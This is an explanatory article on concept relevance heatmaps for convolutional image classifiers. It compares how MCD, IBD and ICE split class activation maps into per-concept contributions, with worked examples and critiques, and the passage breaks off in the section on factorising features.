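# Concept relevance heatmaps in convolutional networks: how much each concept contributes at each place in an image

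## What is a concept relevance heatmap?

A concept relevance heatmap is laid over an image to show how much one visual property, such as a wheel or a stripe of police livery, raised or lowered an image classifier's score for one class at each place in the image. It is a tool of explainable AI, the field that tries to work out why trained models give the outputs they do. An older and better-known tool for image classifiers is the class activation map, a single heatmap of where the evidence for a class lay. Concept relevance heatmaps split that map into one map per property, and these add up to the original. The final layers of many convolutional networks have a structure that makes this split possible.

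### From a photograph to a score

A convolutional network might receive a colour photograph of a police van, cropped to 224 × 224 pixels. It passes the photograph through a stack of layers, each of which slides a set of small filters over its input. At every position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its own weights, adds up the products and, in the most common design, replaces a negative sum with zero. Training sets the weights. The layer's output, called a feature map, is a grid of locations with a list of numbers at each, one for every filter. Each filter's place in the list is called a channel. The next layer slides its own filters over that grid. Some layers move their filters two positions at a time, which halves the grid in each direction, so the deeper grids have fewer locations and each location depends on a larger part of the photograph.

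ResNet-50 is a standard example. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) described it in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* as the fifty-layer member of a family of networks for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The network's grid shrinks from 112 × 112 to 7 × 7 while the number of channels grows from 64 to 2,048, so the photograph of the van ends up as 49 cells, each holding a feature vector of 2,048 numbers. Each cell lines up with a square of 32 × 32 pixels, although pixels outside the square also influence it.

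The network turns this grid into scores in two steps. First, global average pooling averages the 49 feature vectors into one. Then a linear layer computes a score, called a logit, for each of the 1,000 classes. For each class, the layer has a class weight vector **w** of 2,048 weights and a single number *b*, the bias. It multiplies the averaged vector by **w** channel by channel, sums the products and adds *b* to get the logit. Finally, the softmax function converts the 1,000 logits into probabilities.

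The averaging step comes from *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013). Earlier networks fed every number in the last grid into large fully connected layers, which had so many weights that they tended to memorise the training images. Lin, Chen and Yan replaced those layers with averages. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, their network had an error rate of 11.59% with a fully connected layer, 10.88% when they added dropout (a standard remedy for memorising), and 10.41% with averaging instead. They also found the network easier to interpret, because its last layer had one channel per class and each channel could serve as a map of confidence in that class. ResNet-50 keeps the average but puts a linear layer after it, and its 2,048 channels no longer correspond to classes. The design is still used outside photography. *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from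 PAndAS Images* (2025), for example, applies a ResNet-50 with the same 7 × 7 × 2,048 grid to the Andromeda galaxy.

### The class activation map

A map for each class is nevertheless easy to recover. Write $\phi_{xy}$ for the feature vector at the cell in column *x* and row *y*. The network computes the left-hand side of this equation, and the right-hand side has the same value:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{49}\sum_{x,y}\phi_{xy}\Big)\;=\;\frac{1}{49}\sum_{x,y}\mathbf{w}\cdot\phi_{xy}\;=\;\text{logit}-b$$

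The product $\mathbf{w}\cdot\phi_{xy}$ is a sum over channels of weight times value. The network sums over cells first and then over channels. Because it only multiplies and adds between the two sums, their order doesn't matter, and scoring each cell separately and then averaging the scores gives the same result. The 49 scores are the class activation map, or CAM, and their average is the logit without its bias. (Some authors divide each score by the number of cells so that the map sums to the logit, which leaves the pattern unchanged.) Cells with positive values raised the logit, and those with negative values lowered it. Upsampling enlarges the 7 × 7 grid to image size by interpolating between cells, so that the map can be laid over the photograph.

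Bolei Zhou and four colleagues introduced the map in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) and used it to find objects. They removed the last layers of the GoogLeNet classifier to keep a finer grid, then added a convolutional layer, global average pooling and a linear layer. They trained the modified network further on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs that had class labels but no object locations. To draw a box around an object, they kept the part of the map above 20% of its maximum and enclosed the largest connected patch.

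Their test was the localization task of ILSVRC 2014, the yearly ImageNet competition. A system makes five guesses and succeeds if at least one has the right class and a box whose overlap with the true box is more than half the total area the two boxes cover. With only class labels for training, the top-5 error was 37.1%, within three points of the 34.2% for AlexNet, an older network trained with the true boxes. This comparison slightly favors the map. The 37.1% relied on a rule of thumb for picking several boxes from the three most likely classes, and without it the error was 42.9%. A GoogLeNet trained with boxes, which is a more natural comparison, had an error of 26.7%.

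CAM remained competitive at locating objects for some years. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* that its successors had used box annotations to tune their settings. Under a protocol that controlled for this, the five most recent methods at the time had made no major improvement on CAM. Newer methods have since outperformed it. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2025) reported 75.1% top-5 localization accuracy on ImageNet in *TeD-Loc*, and Sabaghi and Oramas (2026) reported 75.6% in *TriLite*, compared with 54.9% for CAM.

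Both papers criticize CAM for covering only the most distinctive parts of an object, such as a dog's head. This is a defect when the map is used to draw boxes around objects, but it is desirable in an explanation, because if the score for "dog" came from the head, the map should be bright there. TriLite covers whole objects partly because it locates them with a module separate from its classifier. Because of that separation, its map does not show how much each place in the image contributed to the classifier's score.

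### What one map cannot distinguish

A class activation map reduces the 2,048 numbers in each cell of the feature map to one. Two very different feature vectors give the same number if their difference is perpendicular to the class weight vector, so a bright patch on the van could come from the livery, the blue lights or the wheels.

A toy case makes the loss visible. Suppose a network had only two cells, left and right, and two channels, the first responding to livery stripes and the second to ladders. For the class "police van" its weights are 2 for stripes and −1 for ladders, since a ladder suggests a fire engine. Two photographs, A and B, might then give these values:

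| | A, left | A, right | B, left | B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature vector (stripes, ladders) | (3, 0) | (1, 2) | (5, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Contribution of stripes | 6 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Contribution of ladders | 0 | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| Class activation map | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The two photographs have the same class activation map and the same logit. In A, the left cell contains only stripes, while in B it contains strong stripes that outweigh a ladder. The right cell is zero in both photographs, but in A this is because a stripe and a ladder cancel out, while in B the cell contains neither.

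Zhou, Sun and colleagues wrote in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (2018) that heatmaps do not give enough information to tell which concepts a network has detected. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues objected in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020) that CAM and similar methods show important areas without identifying key concepts.

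### Splitting the map by concept

The two middle rows of the table are the simplest concept relevance heatmaps, in which each concept is one channel. In a real network, training does not force a channel to represent one nameable property. A property may appear as a pattern across hundreds of channels, and one channel may take part in many patterns. Researchers therefore usually define a concept as a direction in feature space, the space of all possible feature vectors. A direction combines channels in fixed proportions, and the further a feature vector extends along it, the more strongly the concept is present.

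A concept can also be a linear subspace, which contains every weighted sum of several directions. A subspace can represent a property that takes more than one form. For example, wheels seen from the side and wheels seen from the front might each need their own direction. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, argue that linear subspaces are sufficient at the last convolutional layer, because only averaging and a linear layer follow it, and these can separate only linear structures.

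We split the feature vector at each cell into one part for each concept in a given list, plus a remainder for whatever the list does not cover. The dot product of each part with the class weight vector is the amount by which that concept at that cell raised or lowered the logit. A concept relevance heatmap is the grid of these numbers for one concept and one class. Because the parts add up to the feature vector and the scoring is linear, the heatmaps of all the concepts and the remainder add up, cell by cell, to the class activation map. Their averages over the cells add up to the logit without its bias, an equality called the completeness relation.

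Vielhaben and colleagues show such a split for a ResNet-50 classifying an ImageNet photograph of a police van. The method produces subspaces without labels, so the researchers named the five concepts by interpreting example images in which each was strong: windows and livery, livery alone, blue lights, building, and tyres. The first two concepts contributed most of the logit. Only the remainder, which mainly covered the background, contributed negatively.

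Unlike a concept relevance heatmap, a concept activation map shows only how strongly a concept is present at each cell, regardless of class, and has no negative values. A concept can be clearly present in an image and contribute nothing to the score. Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026), in *Why Fake?*, found cases of this in a network that detects faked faces. They extracted 16 concepts and drew a presence map and a contribution map for each, using their own baseline calculation for the contributions. One concept coincided mostly with hair but had a negligible effect on whether the network classified a face as real or fake.

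A concept can also count against a class. *CE-FAM* (2025) estimates a concept's contribution by masking channels. It found that "yellow", a trait of the goldfinch, has a large negative contribution to the class "indigo bunting", a blue bird. A map of presence would show where the yellow is, but not that it counts against the class. Vielhaben and colleagues found that the two kinds of map agree only loosely in the ResNet-50 that classified the police van. The correlation between a concept's activation map and the positive part of its relevance heatmap averaged 0.45.

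### Where the idea came from

Zhou and Torralba, two of the inventors of the class activation map, were also among the first to decompose it. Their 2018 method, Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD), uses a dictionary of 660 labelled objects and parts to split the class weight vector, whereas MCD splits the features. For a photograph that a network classified as "topiary garden", IBD attributed 21% of the score to "hedge", 8% to "palm" and smaller shares to other concepts, including "sculpture" and "flower", with a remainder of 46%. Each concept has its own heatmap. Zhou and colleagues noted that the component maps sum to the class activation map.

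In 2020, Zhang and colleagues published Invertible Concept-based Explanations (ICE), a method that takes its concepts from the network's own feature maps instead of the dictionary. They observed that at the last layer before the averaging, a concept's weight for a class is the same in every image and at every cell. They multiplied that weight by the concept's average presence to get its share of the logit. They did not apply the weight to their heatmaps, which showed only where a concept was present. For a concept that is a single direction, the relevance heatmap is just the presence map times that weight.

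The shortcut fails for subspaces because two cells can contain the same amount of a concept in different mixtures, and only one of those mixtures may raise the class logit. MCD (2023) extended the calculation to this case and named the result a concept relevance heatmap. Its wider definition of a concept allows one concept to raise the logit at one cell and lower it at another. IBD's maps already summed to the CAM once they included the remainder, so Vielhaben and colleagues overstate their case when they call completeness at the level of these heatmaps a unique feature of their framework. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) derives MCD's completeness relation as a special case of a general result about concepts that rebuild the features exactly. Its formulation also covers HU-MCD, a variant from 2025.

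## How is a concept's contribution computed at each location?

A cell's score is the dot product of its feature vector and the class weight vector. MCD divides the feature vector among the concepts, while IBD divides the class weight vector. Given the same list of concepts, each method produces maps that add up to the class activation map. The two methods' maps are identical when the concept vectors are orthogonal, but otherwise the same concept can have very different contributions under each method.

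### Splitting the feature vector

In MCD a concept is a subspace, and the directions that make it up are its basis. To split a feature vector, one takes the basis vectors of all the concepts together and finds the weighted sum of them that comes closest to it, which is an ordinary least-squares problem. The terms that belong to concept *l* form its part, $\phi^{l}$. Whatever the sum misses is the remainder, $\phi^{\perp}$, which is perpendicular to every concept. With *n* concepts, the split at one cell is

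$$\phi_{xy}=\phi^{1}_{xy}+\dots+\phi^{n}_{xy}+\phi^{\perp}_{xy}$$

and the contribution of concept *l* there, which Vielhaben and colleagues call its relevance, is

$$r^{\,l}_{xy}=\phi^{l}_{xy}\cdot\mathbf{w}$$

The same matrix performs the split at every cell of every image, so the maps take little extra computation. They require no gradients or retraining.

Two short proofs give the completeness relation. First, add the contributions of all the concepts and the remainder at one cell:

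$$\sum_{l}r^{\,l}_{xy}=\Big(\sum_{l}\phi^{l}_{xy}\Big)\cdot\mathbf{w}=\phi_{xy}\cdot\mathbf{w}$$

The right-hand side is the class activation map at that cell. Next, average the map of a single concept over all *N* cells:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y}r^{\,l}_{xy}=\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y}\phi^{l}_{xy}\Big)\cdot\mathbf{w}=\bar\phi^{\,l}\cdot\mathbf{w}$$

Here $\bar\phi^{\,l}$ is concept *l*'s part of the pooled feature vector. The second equality holds because least-squares splitting is linear, so splitting before or after pooling gives the same result. The averages of all the maps add up to $\bar\phi\cdot\mathbf{w}$, the logit without its bias.

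The split is unique only if no basis vector, across all the concepts at once, is a weighted sum of the others. Vielhaben and colleagues assume only that no two concepts overlap except at the origin. That is too weak, because three different directions in one plane satisfy it, yet a vector in that plane is a weighted sum of the three in infinitely many ways. A handful of concepts with a few dozen dimensions each can easily meet the stronger condition in a space of 2,048 dimensions.

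*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) removes the remainder by changing the network. It rebuilds the features from concepts inside the classifier and passes only the rebuilt version to the later layers, so whatever the concepts miss cannot affect the score. In one example, a "yellow" concept contributes 4.3% of the logit for "school bus", and the contributions of all the concepts add up to the whole logit. That logit comes from the modified network, whereas MCD explains the network as it was trained.

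### Splitting the class weights

IBD starts from the class weight vector. Zhou and colleagues write it as a weighted sum of concept vectors plus a remainder:

$$\mathbf{w}=s_1\mathbf{q}_1+\dots+s_n\mathbf{q}_n+\mathbf{r}$$

Each $\mathbf{q}_i$ is a single direction of length one. It comes from the weights of a small linear classifier that detects the concept in individual cells. The coefficients $s_i$ are again the solution of a least-squares problem, with the added rule that all of them must be positive. Multiplying both sides by the feature vector at a cell gives

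$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\phi_{xy}=s_1\,\mathbf{q}_1\cdot\phi_{xy}+\dots+s_n\,\mathbf{q}_n\cdot\phi_{xy}+\mathbf{r}\cdot\phi_{xy}$$

so the contribution of concept *i* at the cell is $s_i\,\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\phi_{xy}$. This equation is already the first half of the proof, since its left-hand side is the class activation map. For the second half, average one term over the cells:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y}s_i\,\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\phi_{xy}=s_i\,\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\bar\phi$$

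The result is the concept's share of the logit. The coefficients depend on the class, not the image, so the same split of the weights applies to every image.

The paper calls $\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\phi_{xy}$ a "heatmap", leaving out the coefficient $s_i$, and says that these maps add up to the class activation map. They do so only if each map is multiplied by its coefficient and the remainder is included. Because every $s_i$ is positive, omitting it does not change the pattern within one map, but it makes the maps of different concepts impossible to compare.

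### The bias and the number of cells

Both decompositions sum to the logit minus the bias, *b*. The bias does not depend on any feature of the image, so there is no principled way to assign it to a cell or a concept. Vielhaben and colleagues leave it out of their equation, while Zhou and colleagues keep it as a separate last term, as Zhang and colleagues do in ICE. The omission matters when someone compares two classes, since one may have the higher logit partly because its bias is larger, and none of the heatmaps would show this.

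Another way to deal with the bias *b* is to explain the difference between two logits of the same class, which cancels it. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) use as a baseline the logit of an artificial feature map for which the network's prediction is maximally uncertain. Their heatmaps explain the difference between the photograph's logit and this baseline.

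The MCD paper has a small inconsistency in how it scales its maps. For a grid *W* cells wide and *H* cells high, it defines the class activation map with a factor of 1/(*WH*) and the relevance heatmap without it, but describes the heatmaps as a decomposition of the map. Under these definitions, the heatmaps add up to *WH* times the map, or 49 times on a 7 × 7 grid. Either convention works if it is used for both, because the factor only determines whether a concept's share of the logit is the average or the sum of its heatmap over the cells.

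### A worked example

Suppose a network has two channels on a grid of four cells. The first channel responds to livery stripes and the second to windows. The class "police van" has weights **w** = (1, 1) and zero bias. The list contains two concepts, each a single direction of length one. "Stripes" is **c**₁ = (1, 0), and "striped windows", for vans whose livery runs across the glass, is **c**₂ = (0.6, 0.8).

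The first cell has the feature vector (2, 1). Only **c**₂ has a nonzero second component, so reaching 1 in the second channel takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 units of it. These add 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75 to the first channel, which leaves 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 for **c**₁. The feature vector therefore consists of 1.25 units of each concept. One unit of stripes adds **c**₁ · **w** = 1 to the score, and one unit of striped windows adds **c**₂ · **w** = 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. MCD therefore gives stripes a contribution of 1.25 × 1 = 1.25 and striped windows 1.25 × 1.4 = 1.75. There is no remainder, because two independent directions span the two-channel space.

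For IBD's route, the same arithmetic applies to the class weights. They contain 1.25 units of **c**₂ and 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 units of **c**₁, so *s*₁ = 0.25 and *s*₂ = 1.25. At the first cell **c**₁ · φ = 2 and **c**₂ · φ = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and the contributions are 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and 1.25 × 2 = 2.5. The other cells follow in the same way:

| Feature vector (stripes, windows) | Class activation map | Stripes, by MCD | Striped windows, by MCD | Stripes, by IBD | Striped windows, by IBD |
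|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 3 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| (0, 0.8) | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.15 | 1.25 |
| Mean: (0.9, 0.65) | 1.55 | 0.4125 | 1.1375 | 0.225 | 1.325 |

In every row, each method's two contributions sum to the class activation map. The means sum to the logit, 1.55. Splitting the pooled vector (0.9, 0.65) directly with MCD's method also gives 0.4125 and 1.1375.

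### What a negative contribution means

The third cell contains windows and no stripes, yet MCD gives stripes a contribution of −0.6 there. The only concept on the list that includes windows is striped windows, so MCD describes the cell as one unit of striped windows minus 0.6 units of stripes. Both class weights are positive, so nothing in the cell counts against a police van, but subtracting stripes lowers the score. The −0.6 corrects the 1.4 credited to striped windows, which is more than the cell's total score of 0.8, so either map would be misleading on its own.

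A contribution can also be negative for the more intuitive reason that the concept is present and counts against the class, as a ladder counts against a police van when it suggests a fire engine. For a single direction, the contribution is the amount of the concept times **c** · **w**, so this happens when the amount is positive and **c** · **w** is negative. A negative amount with a positive **c** · **w** gives the same colour on the heatmap, but one can tell the two cases apart by checking the sign of **c** · **w**, which is a single number for each concept and class.

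ICE rules out the first case by allowing only amounts of zero or more. A concept's contributions then have the same sign at every cell, which is the sign of its weight for the class. In the worked example, ICE's best fit at the third cell would be 0.64 units of striped windows and no stripes. The contributions would be 0.896 and 0, with −0.096 in the remainder, so the negative value moves to the part that no concept covers. The rule also makes the split nonlinear, so it matters whether one splits before or after pooling. Stripes would now contribute 0.5625 on average over the four cells, but 0.4125 if the pooled vector were split under the same rule. The contributions still add up to the logit.

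IBD restricts the other factor, the coefficient, to positive values because Zhou and colleagues consider the negation of a concept harder to understand than the concept itself. If a class had weights of 2 for stripes and −1 for ladders, IBD would list stripes but not ladders, and everything that ladders subtract from the score would go into the remainder. An IBD map can still have negative values, since a classifier's weights can be negative in some channels, which can make $\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\phi$ negative. But the method has no straightforward way to show that a concept is evidence against a class, which someone investigating a mistake often wants to know.

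The zero point also differs between methods. In MCD, zero means that the concept's part of the feature vector is absent or has no effect on the score. IBD's classifiers have thresholds above which they report a concept as present, but the contribution formula leaves these out, so zero on an IBD map is not the border between present and absent. Doumanoglou and colleagues measure from the threshold, so a positive amount indicates that the concept is present and a negative one that it is absent. The absence of a concept that favours the class then lowers the score, which is closer to how people give reasons ("it has no stripes, so it is probably not a police van").

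### Why the two routes disagree

At the first cell, MCD assigns stripes a contribution of 1.25, and IBD assigns them 0.5. The difference is clearer at the second cell, which contains only stripes. MCD assigns stripes the whole score of 1, while IBD assigns them a quarter of it and the rest to striped windows, although the cell has no windows.

Both sets of numbers are correct, but they measure the effects of different deletions. MCD's number is the drop in the score from deleting the concept's part of the features, which represent the image. At the first cell, deleting the 1.25 units of striped windows changes the feature vector from (2, 1) to (1.25, 0), and the score falls from 3 to 1.25, a drop of 1.75. IBD's number is the drop from deleting the concept's term from the class weights, which determine how the network judges the class. That changes **w** from (1, 1) to (0.25, 0), and the score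 falls from 3 to 0.5, a drop of 2.5.

The two contributions are equal when the concept vectors are orthogonal. If the vectors also have length one, the amount of a concept in any vector is the dot product of the two, and both contributions become $(\mathbf{c}_i\cdot\phi)(\mathbf{c}_i\cdot\mathbf{w})$. This was true in the earlier example of stripes and ladders, where each concept had its own channel. But training doesn't push concepts toward right angles. By the measure Vielhaben and colleagues used, the subspaces that MCD found within a class in a ResNet-50 were 1.19 radians apart on average, while orthogonal subspaces would be 1.57 apart. When they forced the subspaces to be orthogonal, nearly all the relevance ended up in a single concept.

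Completeness isn't enough to determine which method is better, because it gives only one equation per cell, with as many unknowns as concepts. At the first cell, moving any amount from stripes to striped windows would still leave the two adding up to 3. Comparing the remainders doesn't help either if both methods use the same directions and all of IBD's coefficients come out positive. The remainder maps are then identical, because each is what is left after removing everything in the span of the concepts, and the methods differ only in how they divide the rest among the concepts.

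The MCD paper uses both splits. It divides the features to make its heatmaps, and it divides **w** to score each concept's relevance for the class as a whole, measured by the length of that concept's piece. The two scores need not match. In the worked example, the piece for striped windows is five times as long as the piece for stripes, but the average contribution of striped windows in MCD's heatmaps is less than three times that of stripes.

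### Detecting a concept and representing it

It is more useful to compare methods by what their concept vectors describe. MCD obtains its bases by grouping feature vectors, so they describe what the features are made of. IBD's vectors are classifier weights, so they describe how to detect a concept. Doumanoglou and colleagues call the first kind an encoding direction, along which the network adds a concept to its features. They call the second a decoding direction, which is used to read the concept from the features. A good decoding direction must not respond to other concepts, so it usually differs from the encoding direction.

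The worked example used (0.6, 0.8) in both roles. As an encoding direction it is fine, but as a detector of striped windows it is poor, because it also responds to plain stripes. A detector that ignores plain stripes has to be perpendicular to **c**₁, and (0, 1.25) is, while giving exactly 1 for one unit of **c**₂. The matching detector for stripes is (1, −0.75), which gives 1 for **c**₁ and 0 for **c**₂. Written in terms of these detectors, the class weights are

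$$(1,\,1)=1\times(1,\,-0.75)+1.4\times(0,\,1.25)$$

With these two detectors as its concept vectors, IBD's route gives the same numbers as MCD's at every cell, including 1.25 and 1.75 at the first. The routes agree for any number of independent directions, as long as each receives the kind of vector it is meant for and the two kinds match exactly. Much of the disagreement in the table comes from giving both routes the same vectors.

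The two kinds of direction differ in trained networks. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared classifier weights with patterns. For a concept that is either present or absent, a pattern reduces to the average features of images with the concept minus the average features of images without it. They planted concepts in three sets of images: a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, extra brightness in X-rays of children's hands, and a defining body part in synthetic birds. Since they had each image with and without the concept, they could measure the direction in which it changed the features. The patterns were closer to that direction than the classifier weights were, in all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network and on all three sets. The classifier weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it, which is what their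 training optimises.

Doumanoglou and colleagues compared the encoding and decoding directions in a network that recognised chess pieces and had come to rely on a watermark in the pictures. When they subtracted the watermark's encoding direction from the features wherever they detected the watermark, accuracy on watermarked test images rose by 31 percentage points to 65%. Subtracting the decoding direction instead did not improve accuracy.

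This is a reason to use MCD's calculation with clusters of features and IBD's with classifier weights. The published methods are still not equivalent, because IBD trains each concept's classifier separately, against everything else in its dictionary. There is no reason to expect the few classifiers selected for a class to be exact counterparts of the directions in which the network encodes those concepts.

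Doumanoglou and colleagues learn each concept's encoding and decoding directions together. To compute the concept's contribution at a cell, they subtract the decoding direction's baseline reading from its reading at that cell. They then multiply the result by the dot product of the encoding direction with the class weights, which is the same for all images. This has the same form as MCD's calculation for single directions. Because the learned directions match only approximately, the full sum needs a correction term as well as a remainder. Vanian and colleagues used these maps for their detector of faked faces.

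The paper contrasts its maps with earlier ones, including IBD's, which it says only locate concepts. That is fair for IBD maps without the coefficients, but IBD maps that include them also quantify contributions.

### Relevance and activation

In MCD, the value of a concept activation map at a cell is the length of the concept's part of the feature vector, $|\phi^{l}_{xy}|$. Relevance and activation are related by

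$$r^{\,l}_{xy}=|\phi^{l}_{xy}|\,|\mathbf{w}|\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the part and the class weight vector. Activation leaves out the angle, and so also the sign.

For a concept with several dimensions, the angle can change from cell to cell. Suppose "wheel" is a plane with two perpendicular directions, one for wheels seen from the side and one for wheels seen from the front, and a class's weights for them are 1 and −1, respectively. A cell with 3 units of side view has an activation of 3 and a relevance of 3. A cell with 3 units of front view has the same activation but a relevance of −3. A cell with 3 units of each has the highest activation of the three, about 4.2, but a relevance of zero.

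If a concept were a single direction with amounts of zero or more and a positive weight for the class, its activation map and relevance heatmap would be proportional, and their correlation would be exactly 1. Vielhaben and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.45 on ten ImageNet classes. They present it as a sanity check that relevance is high where a concept is strong, but it is low enough to make an activation map a poor substitute for a relevance heatmap. This correlation leaves out negative relevance values, about which an activation map contains no information.

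Activation maps can also mislead when concepts are not orthogonal. In the worked example, the activation of stripes at the four cells is 1.25, 1, 0.6 and 0. The third cell has no stripes, but its activation is positive because MCD subtracted 0.6 units of stripes there and a length cannot be negative. The activations also do not add up to anything useful. At the first cell, both concepts have an activation of 1.25, while the feature vector has a length of about 2.24. Vielhaben and colleagues divide all the activations in an image by the length of its longest feature vector, which makes them easier to display. Dividing relevance heatmaps in the same way would break the completeness relation unless the logit were scaled too.

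Activation maps are still better for working out what a concept is, because the class does not affect them. But some work presents them as if they showed relevance. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) describes its concept heatmaps as explanations of "localized evidence", but they show the amount of each concept at each cell, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and do not use the class weights. The rescaling gives every concept the same peak, so a concept that is barely present looks as strong as one that is abundant.

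## Where do the concepts come from, and how does the choice change the maps?

The completeness relation holds for any list of independent directions, whether or not they represent anything, as long as a remainder covers what the list misses. A researcher could draw five directions at random, give them plausible names and still get heatmaps that, together with the remainder, add up to the class activation map in every cell. An exact sum is therefore no evidence that the network uses the listed concepts.

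The police van from the worked example makes this concrete. One of its cells had the feature vector (2, 1), the class weights were (1, 1), and the score was 3. Here is MCD's split of that cell for four different lists:

| Concepts on the list | First concept | Second concept | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes (1, 0) | 2 | none | 1 |
| Stripes (1, 0) and windows (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Stripes (1, 0) and striped windows (0.6, 0.8) | 1.25 | 1.75 | 0 |
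| Two arbitrary directions, (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) | 3.08 | −0.08 | 0 |

Every row sums to 3. The arbitrary directions seem to give the cleanest explanation, with one concept contributing nearly everything. Adding striped windows to the list lowers the contribution of stripes from 2 to 1.25, although the image, the network and the direction for stripes are unchanged. A concept's heatmap therefore depends on the other concepts on the list as well as its own direction.

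A similar problem affects concept bottleneck models, which compute concept scores from a network's features and train a new classifier on those scores alone. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) replaced the concepts with random directions. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random directions, and named concepts did only marginally better than the same number of random ones. This is because a classifier can reconstruct the original features from the scores on enough random directions. These models need many random directions to do well because they have no remainder, whereas heatmaps have one and can satisfy the completeness relation with a single random direction.

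Justifying a set of concepts requires other evidence, such as how much of the class weights the set covers for its size, whether people can recognise the concepts, or whether deleting them changes the network's decision.

### A dictionary of labelled concepts

IBD takes its concepts from Broden, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined and named what is visible. Zhou and colleagues kept the objects and parts that appeared in at least ten images, which left 660 concepts in about 30,000 images. They shrank the outlines to the size of the feature grid so that each cell had its own labels. They then trained linear classifiers to supply the concept vectors. Because most concepts are absent from most cells, they used 20 negative examples for every positive one and ran five rounds of searching for the negatives that were hardest to classify.

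To explain a class, IBD starts with an empty list. It tries adding each concept vector in turn, refits all the coefficients to the class weights while keeping them positive, and keeps the vector that leaves the smallest remainder. It then repeats the search to add another. IBD aims for a short list, partly for readability and partly because a long list could fit the weights too easily. ResNet-18, one of the networks in the study, has only 512 channels in its last grid, so all 660 concept vectors, with coefficients of either sign, could probably reproduce any class weights there exactly, even random ones.

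In the "topiary garden" example, the concepts ranked below "hedge" and "palm" included "tail" (6.60%), "brush" (5.72%) and "sheep" (4.53%). Gardeners clip bushes into animals, so "tail" and "sheep" may be apt, but the sheep detector may also respond to any rounded, woolly texture. The percentages do not show which explanation is right, because they measure how much a direction affects the score, not whether its label is accurate.

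The same doubt applies to what IBD seems to show about a network's mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found that "airplane" contributed to VGG16's correct prediction of "crosswalk" and "sofa" to its correct prediction of "market", and they suggest that this older network may be right for the wrong reasons. But VGG16's concept detectors were also worse, with a mean average precision (a measure of detection quality with a maximum of 1) of 0.691, compared with 0.784 for ResNet-18 and 0.804 for ResNet-50. The odd contributions may therefore come from errors in the detectors rather than in the network.

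For scene classification with ResNet-50, the mean remainder was 65.9%, so the dictionary leaves most of the network's behaviour unexplained. The paper's two main illustrations make the method look better than it does on average, with remainders of 46% for the topiary garden and 40% for a living room. Zhou and colleagues add that even a very large dictionary might not bring the remainder to zero, since a network can rely on visual features that match no human concept. However, the remainder overstates what the dictionary lacks, because it also includes evidence against a class, which IBD cannot express with its positive coefficients.

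### When a detector misses its concept

A detector learns from one set of pictures and is then used on another. Schmalwasser and colleagues measured the effect of this difference with synthetic images of objects whose shape, colour and texture were known. They trained detectors for the same concepts on pictures that looked very different, such as abstract patterns. These detectors were 98% accurate on their own pictures but only 77% accurate on the synthetic images. The cosine between their directions and the reference directions was 0.47, compared with 0.96 for detectors trained on the synthetic images (1 is a perfect match).

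The final classifier hid the failure by learning to classify every image correctly from the faulty concept scores. When the researchers replaced it with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes, accuracy fell to 21%. An IBD heatmap offers no comparable check, because the maps add up whether or not the detector found the right concept.

The researchers also offer a check that needs no concept labels for the target images, which is to train a simple classifier to tell the two sets of images apart by their features. The more easily the classifier separates them, the less one should trust the detectors. In their tests, this ease of separation had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the detectors' actual errors. Broden consists largely of everyday scenes, so the check would be most useful before applying Broden's detectors to a network for, say, medical images.

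IBD also allows only one direction per label. In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) found perpendicular directions without labels by rotating the axes of feature space until each cell responded strongly to only a few of them. They then named each axis after the Broden concept it matched best. Their axes had a higher total match with Broden's outlines than IBD's vectors did, but IBD covered more distinct concepts. Several axes often received the same name, which suggests that one concept can occupy more than one direction.

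They also found that IBD's vectors in ResNet-18 were 85.7 degrees apart on average, which they take as evidence that interpretable directions should be perpendicular. This is weak evidence, since two random directions in 512 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. The exceptions matter more for the heatmaps. The closest pair of vectors was only 45.5 degrees apart, and when two concepts are that similar, the search is likely to give the first one it adds much of the credit that could have gone to the other.

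### Factorising the features

ICE needs no labels. Zhang and colleagues collected the feature vectors from many images of one class in a matrix *V*, with one row for each cell and one column for each channel, and approximated it by the product of two smaller matrices:

$$V = SP + U$$

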